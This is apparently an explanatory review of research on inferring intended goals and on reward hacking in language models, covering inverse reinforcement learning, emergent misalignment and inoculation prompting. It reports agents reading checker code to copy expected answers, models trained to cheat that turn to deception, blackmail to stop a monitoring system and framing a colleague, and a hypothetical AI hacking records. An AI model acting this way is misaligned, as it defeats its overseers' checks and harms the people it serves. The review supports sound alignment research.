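Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an agent with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The agent has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because real agents have neither the table nor the computing power, and he thinks even this version is far from solved.

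Accurate prediction, the usual aim in machine learning, is not enough to identify Alice's mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of her would predict that she leaves lava out of her formula, but it would not label the omission as a mistake. An agent that relied on this model could only do what she would have done. To do better, the agent needs a model of her errors to distinguish the parts of her behaviour it should keep from those it should discard. Christiano therefore regards the error model as the main part of the problem, although researchers usually settle for something simple, such as random noise.

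He doubts that anyone can find the right error model by studying what the brain "really" optimises for. The answer is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their wishes. He also expects that fully describing how people fall short of their goals would be about as hard as fully describing their behaviour.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks. People drive from one place to another fairly rationally, and a simple model of their errors fits well enough. He doesn't expect one to work for designing a city or running a company. He still calls the overall approach particularly promising, and suggests that success in simple tasks might become a building block for something more general.

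### What a slightly wrong model costs

An imperfect model of the author would matter less if small errors in the model led only to small errors in the inferred objective. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines when this is true for agents that learn rewards by watching people act.

In the worst case, a small error in an agent's model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward it infers. Suppose people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal, and an agent has observed a few presses. Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the agent's model, and for whom each observed press was the most likely choice. The squared error in the agent's estimate of her reward is still more than half the largest possible. They alter her probabilities only in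 very narrow spikes at the exact presses the agent saw, which hardly changes her overall behaviour but greatly changes what the observations are evidence for. The researchers consider this contrived, and real biases are unlikely to coincide with the particular choices an observer sees.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more attractive again. If both the real person and the agent's model meet the condition, then:

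expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between real and assumed behaviour

The constant c reflects how sharply the evidence favours one reward over others near it. Halving the difference in behaviour halves the limit on the error. The researchers found a simple navigation problem that doesn't meet the condition, even though the condition sounds natural. They warn that anyone who relies on the limit where it doesn't hold could get a catastrophically bad result without knowing.

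In their experiments, the agent's estimate of the reward became steadily more accurate as its model of human behaviour improved. Some experiments used simulated biases, such as short-sightedness. In another, ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually shifted the agent's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation. As they did so, the agent estimated the pad's location more accurately.

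But the researchers knew where the pad was, so a crash short of it was obviously a mistake. An agent without that knowledge might conclude that the player meant to come down there. The proof also assumes that a single reward fits the data best once the agent has the right model of the person. Hong and colleagues treat the possibility that several rewards fit equally well as a separate issue, so their results don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Hong and colleagues show that a better model of people is worth having, but not how an agent could recognise one.

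Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes the standard models of behaviour can tolerate. An agent that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any. One that assumes people merely favour better actions still learns which actions are best as long as the person's most likely action in each situation is the best one. It can also be wrong about the size of β without misjudging which policies the person prefers. These results hold for an agent that knows the person's entire policy, but β still affects how much Rob can conclude from one formula.

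With any of the standard models, even the smallest mistake about the discount rate (how much less someone values a reward for each step they have to wait) can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The same is true of mistakes about what the person's actions lead to.

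Suppose a reward function gives 99 points for entering a room and takes away 100 for leaving it one step later. To someone who discounts by 1 per cent a step, the later loss is worth 99 points, so visiting the room makes no difference. To someone who discounts by 2 per cent, the loss is worth 98, so each visit gains a point. If the bonus and the penalty were a million times larger, each visit would gain the second person a million points. An agent that is wrong about the discount rate by one percentage point could therefore mistake indifference for an overwhelming preference.

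This is again a worst case, since it allows for any reward function anyone could write down. Skalse and Abate accept that a shorter list of candidates might avoid it, provided the true reward is still on the list. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. A reward of 0.001 for eating cake is numerically very close to one of −0.001, but an agent maximising the first would eat cake and an agent maximising the second would avoid it.

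An agent can also misinterpret a written goal if it is wrong about how the author wrote it. Most participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment scored states one at a time, so an agent that assumed they were thinking about total scores would misread what they wanted.

In *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), a short talk, Dragan assessed her work with Hong and Bhatia. She called the usual model of people as noisily rational "completely wrong", though sometimes useful, and said that log-concavity was probably not true of people either, "but almost". She thought better models of people would probably lead to better reward models, but admitted that she had long been trying to build them and had made little progress. In a second talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), she recommended that agents stay uncertain about the reward. This uncertainty stops them from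 reading too much into accidental patterns in people's feedback, but doesn't protect them from feedback that is biased in a consistent direction.

### Assumptions that people share

People work out each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Because their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which wishes are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. An agent that had these assumptions could draw the same conclusions we do.

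Such assumptions can be very productive. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people plan a little, act, and then plan again, which lets an agent infer what someone was trying to do even from a plan that fails. A known bias can even be more informative than perfect rationality. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person has to move near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can tell which one it is.

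Skalse and Abate consider a case where there is a 99 per cent chance that the true reward belongs to some set of ordinary rewards. An agent that always chooses from that set will be right at least 99 per cent of the time, provided its model of people is good enough for rewards in the set. Rob could likewise assume that Alice has ordinary wishes. It would then be right to avoid lava for nearly every author, but wrong to do so for the rare engineer who had built a heatproof robot.

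The agreement between people has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. These disagreements hardly matter in the lava case, which almost everybody would call an oversight. They matter more if Rob has to decide whether Alice refuses a small risk because of a wish or a bias.

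Language models may have picked up many of these assumptions from what people write. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards. By 2024, she could ask Google's Gemini and get the answer that the person would probably want to keep it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the model has learned people's verdicts about such cases, which its developers assume are right. However, models' answers were not yet stable. Dragan asked a model whether it would make people think they were happy if really improving their lives was too hard. Its answer was no when she also asked for an explanation, but yes when she asked for only a yes or no.

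### Learning the mistakes, or asking about them

If nobody can write down a good model of human error, an agent might be able to learn one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) tested this by replacing the usual assumptions about how people plan with an adjustable planner that software fitted to people's behaviour. This could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the adjustable planner is only approximate, and using it in place of an exact one worsened the results much more than learning the bias improved them. The researchers concluded that agents would need a mixture of data and known human biases for the foreseeable future.

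Even a much better adjustable planner would need a starting point. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an approach that first assumes people are noisily rational, then adapts to their systematic errors. Researchers could also study people on tasks whose objective the researchers already know, so that mistakes are visible. Both approaches use something beyond the observed behaviour, as the theorem requires. The second also assumes that people make the same mistakes when nobody has told them what to aim for.

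That assumption is doubtful for written goals. Suppose the engineers give Alice fifty cards, each describing an objective, and ask her to write a formula for each one. They would learn a lot about how often she flips a sign or misjudges a total, but little about what she forgets, such as lava, when she works out an objective herself, because the objectives on the cards are already worked out. If a card mentions lava, she will be reminded of it, and if it doesn't, she has no reason to include it.

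The agent could also ask. Christiano's agent may ask the user clarifying questions, and his table of everything a person would do includes her answers to every possible question. These answers are also behaviour, so an agent needs an assumption about how they relate to her wishes. Alice can't justify that assumption by saying she answers well, because that is itself an answer. A modest assumption is often enough. If Rob assumes that people usually know whether they want their robot destroyed and will say so, he only needs to ask Alice one question about lava.

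Questions work less well when the author can't see what she is approving. Dragan imagines asking an AI system to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The system hacks into the restaurant's records and replaces someone else's name with hers. She sees the reservation and gives the system a thumbs up, although she would have objected if she had known how it got the table. To interpret her approval correctly, the system would need to know what she believed when she gave it.

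### Acting without knowing

An agent may not need to identify the objective if it can find a plan that is acceptable under every objective it considers possible. This helps only after somebody has ruled out some objectives. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that Everitt and colleagues' result about corrupted rewards applies here too, so no policy is safe if every reward function is possible.

The possibility that an objective is reversed is enough to leave Rob with no reason to act. Suppose Rob can't rule out that Alice wants the exact opposite of what she seems to want, and gives both possibilities equal weight. A plan worth 10 points under one objective is worth −10 under the other, so every plan has an average value of zero. If Rob plans for the worst case, the best it can do is choose a plan that scores zero either way, such as standing still.

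To act usefully, Rob has to rule out the reversed objectives, which requires far less than finding the right one. If Rob can't tell whether Alice dreads lava or doesn't care about it, it can go around the lava, which takes a few extra steps and is acceptable in either case. The theorem implies that Rob can't rule out the reversed objectives from behaviour alone. A very weak assumption, that Alice is not systematically working against herself, would be enough.

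Attributing too much to error is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent convinced that a person plans badly can expect to serve her wishes better by taking control of her decisions. It might even expect to gain by changing her wishes. If the agent assigns a small probability to her real wishes being whatever it makes them, it can give her new wishes that are very easy to satisfy, and the gain may outweigh the small probability.

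### If there is no single intended objective

These replies all assume that Alice had an intended objective. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

The argument for this view is that "wishes" and "mistakes" belong to a simplified description of a person, and that more than one such description is reasonable. An extremely detailed model of Alice would predict every key she pressed without mentioning wishes. In a very crude model, everything she typed would count as what she wanted. Many models between these two describe her about equally well but separate her wishes from her mistakes differently, and no further fact about her makes one of them correct.

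We can still say that people have made mistakes. The programmers whose boat went round in circles collecting points wanted it to win the race, and they misjudged what the points would lead to. That is the best explanation of what happened, and we can accept it without a complete theory of their values. But it doesn't follow that the programmers have a settled ranking of every possible outcome, including those they have never thought about. Alice may care more about the grass after a morning's gardening and more about saving a minute when she is late for work, and neither preference has to be a mistake.

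On this view, an agent could still look for an interpretation that Alice would accept. People have preferences about how others should interpret them. Alice might want her considered opinions to count for more than her moods, or want Rob to leave hard cases to her. But these preferences can also be vague or contradictory, and Rob would have to infer them from the same kind of evidence as her other preferences, so the theorem applies to them too.

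Rob could also keep several reasonable interpretations of the goal, act where they agree, and ask Alice where they differ. Nearly all of them would agree about lava. They would differ on how much grass a saved minute is worth, but Alice might not have had a preference about that before Rob asked. She would then be making up her mind as she answered, and Rob could affect her answer by choosing when to ask.

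## What present AI systems do with knowledge of how they were trained

A language model may have learned enough from its training text to guess what a goal was for, whereas Rob knows nothing about people except what its engineers put into its prior. The model's developers can give it a goal in a prompt or through training.

A model that behaves as its developers hoped may have inferred what they meant, may have worked out only what earns a high score, or may only be repeating patterns from its training text. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by looking at cases where the score and the intention differ, or by changing the explanation that comes with a task and keeping everything else the same.

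### Guessing the task from the map

The AI Safety Gridworlds, which Leike and colleagues published in 2017, are small maps for testing agents. On some of them, the visible reward differs from a hidden score that reflects what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the maps to four language models from 2025. The prompts contained the map, the agent's identity and the available moves, but no goal or description of the scoring. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 moves on each map.

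One map, Boat Race, is a small circuit with arrows on some of its tiles. The designers want the agent to complete laps, and it gains visible reward by crossing an arrow in the right direction. But it can also collect reward by stepping on and off the same arrow, much like the boat that circled for points. On another map, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. The designers want the agent to always stay off this tile, but the agent loses visible reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present.

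| Model | Boat Race, visible | Boat Race, hidden | Absent Supervisor, visible | Absent Supervisor, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |

Qwen3-Thinking, which reasons at length before each move, completed laps and came close to the highest possible hidden score. GPT-5-mini tended to get stuck. In one episode, it moved back and forth between two squares for the last part of the run, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was doing so. Giving GPT-5-mini more time to reason raised its hidden score only to 21.2.

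Qwen3-Thinking could hardly have learned from the visible reward that the designers wanted laps. Çağatan and Zhao later trained smaller models on that reward, and these learned to step back and forth on one arrow. They earned about 22 points of visible reward, almost as much as Qwen3-Thinking earned by doing laps, while their hidden score ended near zero. As with Alice's formula and the lava, the visible reward was much the same for the intended behaviour and the unintended one. Qwen3-Thinking must have got the idea of laps elsewhere, presumably from what a ring of arrows usually means.

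This is the best evidence in the study that a model inferred an intention. However, the maps have been public since 2017, and the model may have recognised this one, even though Çağatan and Zhao left out the descriptions to make that less likely. A model that had never seen the map would still have read about many race tracks, and it could follow the arrows with very little thought about what the person who drew them intended.

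The researchers told Qwen3-Instruct to complete laps, to test whether the models had failed only because they hadn't been told the goal. This raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what Qwen3-Thinking achieved without being told. The remaining shortfall could be due to a failure to act on the goal or to poor navigation, and the scores don't show which.

In Absent Supervisor, the models probably weren't exploiting the scoring, although the gap between their visible and hidden scores suggests that they were. All four preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, whereas a model that understood the scoring would have taken the long way round when the supervisor was present. These models seem simply to have headed for the target, which requires no inference about the designers or the scorer.

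Good scores can be just as misleading. A third map has a tile that may shut the agent down, and the hidden score reflects whether the agent avoids interfering with the shutdown. Qwen3-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum. But its reasoning shows that it mistook the letter I, which marks the tile, for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, was shut down, and concluded that it had picked up the object.

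After training on the visible reward, the smaller models showed a gap between visible reward and hidden score that they did not have before. In Absent Supervisor, the largest, with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), reached about 40 points of visible reward and about 25 of hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this gap to a lack of exploration. The models find the shortcut immediately and never try the safe route, so training never reinforces it. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the gap but did not prevent it.

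On an island map, some of the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Each step lost the model a point and drowning ended the episode, so drowning early scored better than wandering. The researchers' records show the models mistaking water for the goal. Training could also produce this habit in a system that did not know anyone was scoring it.

### What a prompt leaves out

Manheim and Garrabrant classified the ways pursuing a proxy can go wrong, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* applies their classification to users' prompts.

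A request to "make it fast" works as long as fast code also tends to be good code, but an agent that pushes hard enough on speed will write code nobody can maintain. An agent that pushes too hard for maximum test coverage will write tests that run every line and check nothing. If a user asks for unit tests because well-tested programs tend to be correct, an agent can add the tests without the careful work that usually accompanies them. An agent can also deliberately exploit the difference between the request and the intention, for instance by reading the source code of the program that checks its work and copying the expected answers.

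The first three requests leave out something most programmers would supply. A model that has read a lot of code and many arguments between programmers probably has enough information to do the same. In the fourth case, an agent can know that the user didn't want the answers copied, so missing information isn't the problem.

The paper uses Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agent runs in which models work on command-line tasks and a program checks the results. In 3,632 of these runs, the agent earned the reward by cheating. The agents often began by finding and inspecting the checking program before they worked out an exploit. A detector that the researchers trained to recognise cheating drew about 54 per cent of its signal from the first fifth of each run.

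These agents certainly found out about the scorer, but each had an extra instruction in its prompt telling it to cheat, so they were also doing what the prompt asked. The 2,352 comparison runs without that instruction were included because the agent solved the task honestly. We therefore can't use these numbers to estimate how often an agent with an ordinary request would exploit what the request leaves out, or how often it would work out what the user meant.

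Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose that models can learn to study the scorer without being instructed to. They reason that a score compresses what people want, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same mark, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. They argue that a model that learns enough such shortcuts acquires a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task.

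Compression explains why a score may fail to convey an intention, but it doesn't show that the model has a concept of an evaluator. The smaller models that stepped on and off an arrow had also found a shortcut. To show that a model has learned the general strategy, an experimenter would have to change the evaluator, keep the task the same, and see whether the model adjusts.

### Changing the explanation during training

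Models can also learn the wrong lesson from training. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a particular set of examples) to write insecure code without telling the user also makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. It may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, training on the same code no longer appeared to have this effect.

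The apparent reason is that the request explains the code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious assistant would write insecure code unasked half the time, that a helpful one would do so one time in a hundred, and that we start out 99 per cent sure that an assistant is helpful. After one insecure answer, the chance that it is malicious rises from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code and both assistants would have complied, the chance would stay at 1 per cent.

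Two groups turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. Developers take training examples that contain bad behaviour and add an instruction asking for that behaviour. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

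They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment. The first contained insecure code, the second contained examples of cheating on tasks, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the instruction greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour, but the model still learned the narrow habit in the data.

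In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. When the training requests asked for code that worked only on that test, the model cheated less afterwards and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

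Both groups checked that the content of the instruction mattered. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, an instruction describing a model whose code often has a subtle error reduced emergent misalignment, while a very similar one describing only a model that users often ask for code did not. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the use of C#, worked much worse than relevant ones.

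One explanation is that the model treats the instruction as the reason the training data looks as it does, so it no longer needs to attribute the data to malice. The model would then be inferring something from how the data was produced, though mainly about what kind of assistant would give such answers. It need not consider the developers or what they wanted.

A simpler explanation, which Tan and colleagues favour, is that the instruction makes the training data less surprising to the model. This doesn't require the model to infer anyone's intentions. In ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model initially gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1 per cent, the penalty is about 6.9, and training tends to change the model substantially. If an instruction first raises that probability to 90 per cent, the penalty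 is about 0.1 and little has to change.

Tan and colleagues tested this by inventing two characters for a small model, one who always wrote in capitals and one who always spoke Spanish. They first taught the model the characters' habits, then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. Telling the model it was the Spanish speaker worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish, but telling it that it was the other character had a weaker effect than asking for capitals. A character the model had only just learned to associate with a habit could therefore replace an explicit instruction, at least sometimes.

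Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training and compared this with how well it worked as an inoculation. In four of their tests, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That fits the simpler explanation. But no instruction made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, and some still worked very well as inoculations for it. The researchers suspect that the model could not yet follow instructions. It may have learned to do so during the same training, in which case the simpler explanation could still hold.

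The method is also sensitive to wording in a way that an understanding of intentions doesn't easily explain. In one test, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to agree with users who were always right, and the model learned to agree with users who were wrong as well. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped prevent this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

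### Meaning or resemblance

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that bad behaviour learned from training data sometimes returns when a new prompt means the opposite of the one used in training. A model that had understood why the data contained that behaviour should not respond this way.

The researchers returned to the models trained on insecure code requested for classes. As before, these models almost never misbehaved on ordinary questions. The researchers then put the same questions inside a request for class materials, with a note saying that the answer would contain no intentional errors and was for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to these 7.1 per cent of the time on average. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect, and it was very small in GPT-4o. The request gave an innocent reason both in training and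 in the test, so a model that had learned from that reason should have had no cause to misbehave.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many ordinary ones. The model then called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question asked for its name in a certain format. Training with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this behaviour when the instruction was later absent, but when it was present, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. The instructions "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also often made the model call itself Hitler, although this varied greatly between training runs. A model trained with a different inoculation instruction reacted only to wording very close to that instruction.

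The same study includes an example that involves no instruction. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions safely. When someone said they were bored on a road trip, none of its answers were misaligned, but when they said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent were. The model had learned to associate fish in its training data with harmful behaviour, and nobody could have intended that association to extend to fishing trips.

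Resemblance doesn't explain everything, however, because the instruction about subtle errors and the one that only mentioned code were also very similar, yet only the first worked. An instruction's content evidently affects how much the model changes in training, while its wording can later cue the old behaviour.

The cues are weaker when a model trains on answers it has written itself. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction included. It then misbehaved 11.6 per cent of the time when given that instruction, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's falsehoods. It never misbehaved when instructed to give correct answers instead. The model had lied because the instruction told it to, so the instruction already accounted for everything it was learning. Training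 on self-written answers also reduced misbehaviour in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

This matters because in reinforcement learning, models usually learn from their own attempts. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that inoculation prompting reduced broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the result. Jose and Stastny gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. The model learned to cheat nearly all the time and became more willing to deceive users, to blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, and to frame a colleague for breaking the law.

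When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but more broadly it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues tried a similar replication on other models and found no measurable benefit, so the technique may depend on the model or the details of the training.

### Explaining a goal in advance

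An inoculation instruction has to be short, and developers have to attach it to the training they want to explain. They could instead use a longer document to explain to a model once, in advance, what they are trying to achieve and how their training may go wrong. This specification would include some information about how it was produced, much as Yudkowsky wanted an AI to have its programmers' reasons as well as their conclusions.

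Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. According to Jose and Stastny, Anthropic uses the document to train Claude, and the document explicitly includes inoculation prompting. A model can therefore learn from such a document how it is trained as well as how it should behave. Jose and Stastny tested, on a smaller scale, whether this knowledge changes what a model learns from later training.

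They generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama on these before training it on the programming problems. The documents contained the same message that had worked as an instruction, but the model now had to retain it on its own during a later stage of training. Other researchers, including Marks and colleagues in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), have used such documents to create misaligned models for study.

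The model seemed to have accepted the message. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, kept to this view when the researchers argued with it, and applied it to related questions. It also judged its own cheating more kindly than the original model did. A developer who had only asked the model about cheating would have concluded that the documents had worked. But when the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had received no explanation. On a combined measure where higher is worse, its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without an explanation.

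Some of this difference came from the documents themselves, because the model that had read them was more willing to interfere with the monitoring system even before it learned to cheat. When the researchers left out the test for such interference, the models that had read the documents still did worse after learning to cheat.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association between reward hacking and bad AI that the model had already learned from ordinary text. One of their sample documents praises reward hacking but opens with the cautionary story of the boat going round in circles. A text that tries to correct an association usually has to mention it, and a system that learns mainly from which ideas occur together may learn more from the mention than from the correction.

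A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents saying that models that cheat tend to judge moral questions by consequences. Llama did not strongly associate cheating with this kind of moral reasoning beforehand. After training on the documents and learning to cheat, it gave reasons based on consequences significantly more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. Li and colleagues had obtained a similar result in 2026 by connecting a preference for certain cheeses with pro-American values, so that training a model in one encouraged the other.

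In these experiments, text about a model's character changed what the model later learned from training. The documents about moral reasoning described two traits as going together, and when the model acquired one, it tended to acquire the other. The documents gave it no better insight into what its developers wanted. The result is easier to explain as learned association than as inference about intent, and it is not evidence that the model was reasoning about the scorer.

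Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one set of problems. Their documents came to about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). A company may use much more text to train a model on its constitution, and they acknowledge that training on that scale might work better. The other evidence they cite is not very encouraging. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that training on documents about good AI behaviour improved a model's scores on tests that resembled the documents, but the improvement often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training. Khursheed and colleagues (2026) compared models trained only on conversations that followed a constitution with models also trained on documents. The documents did not improve alignment, and the models trained on them misbehaved more when a prompt contained the right cue.
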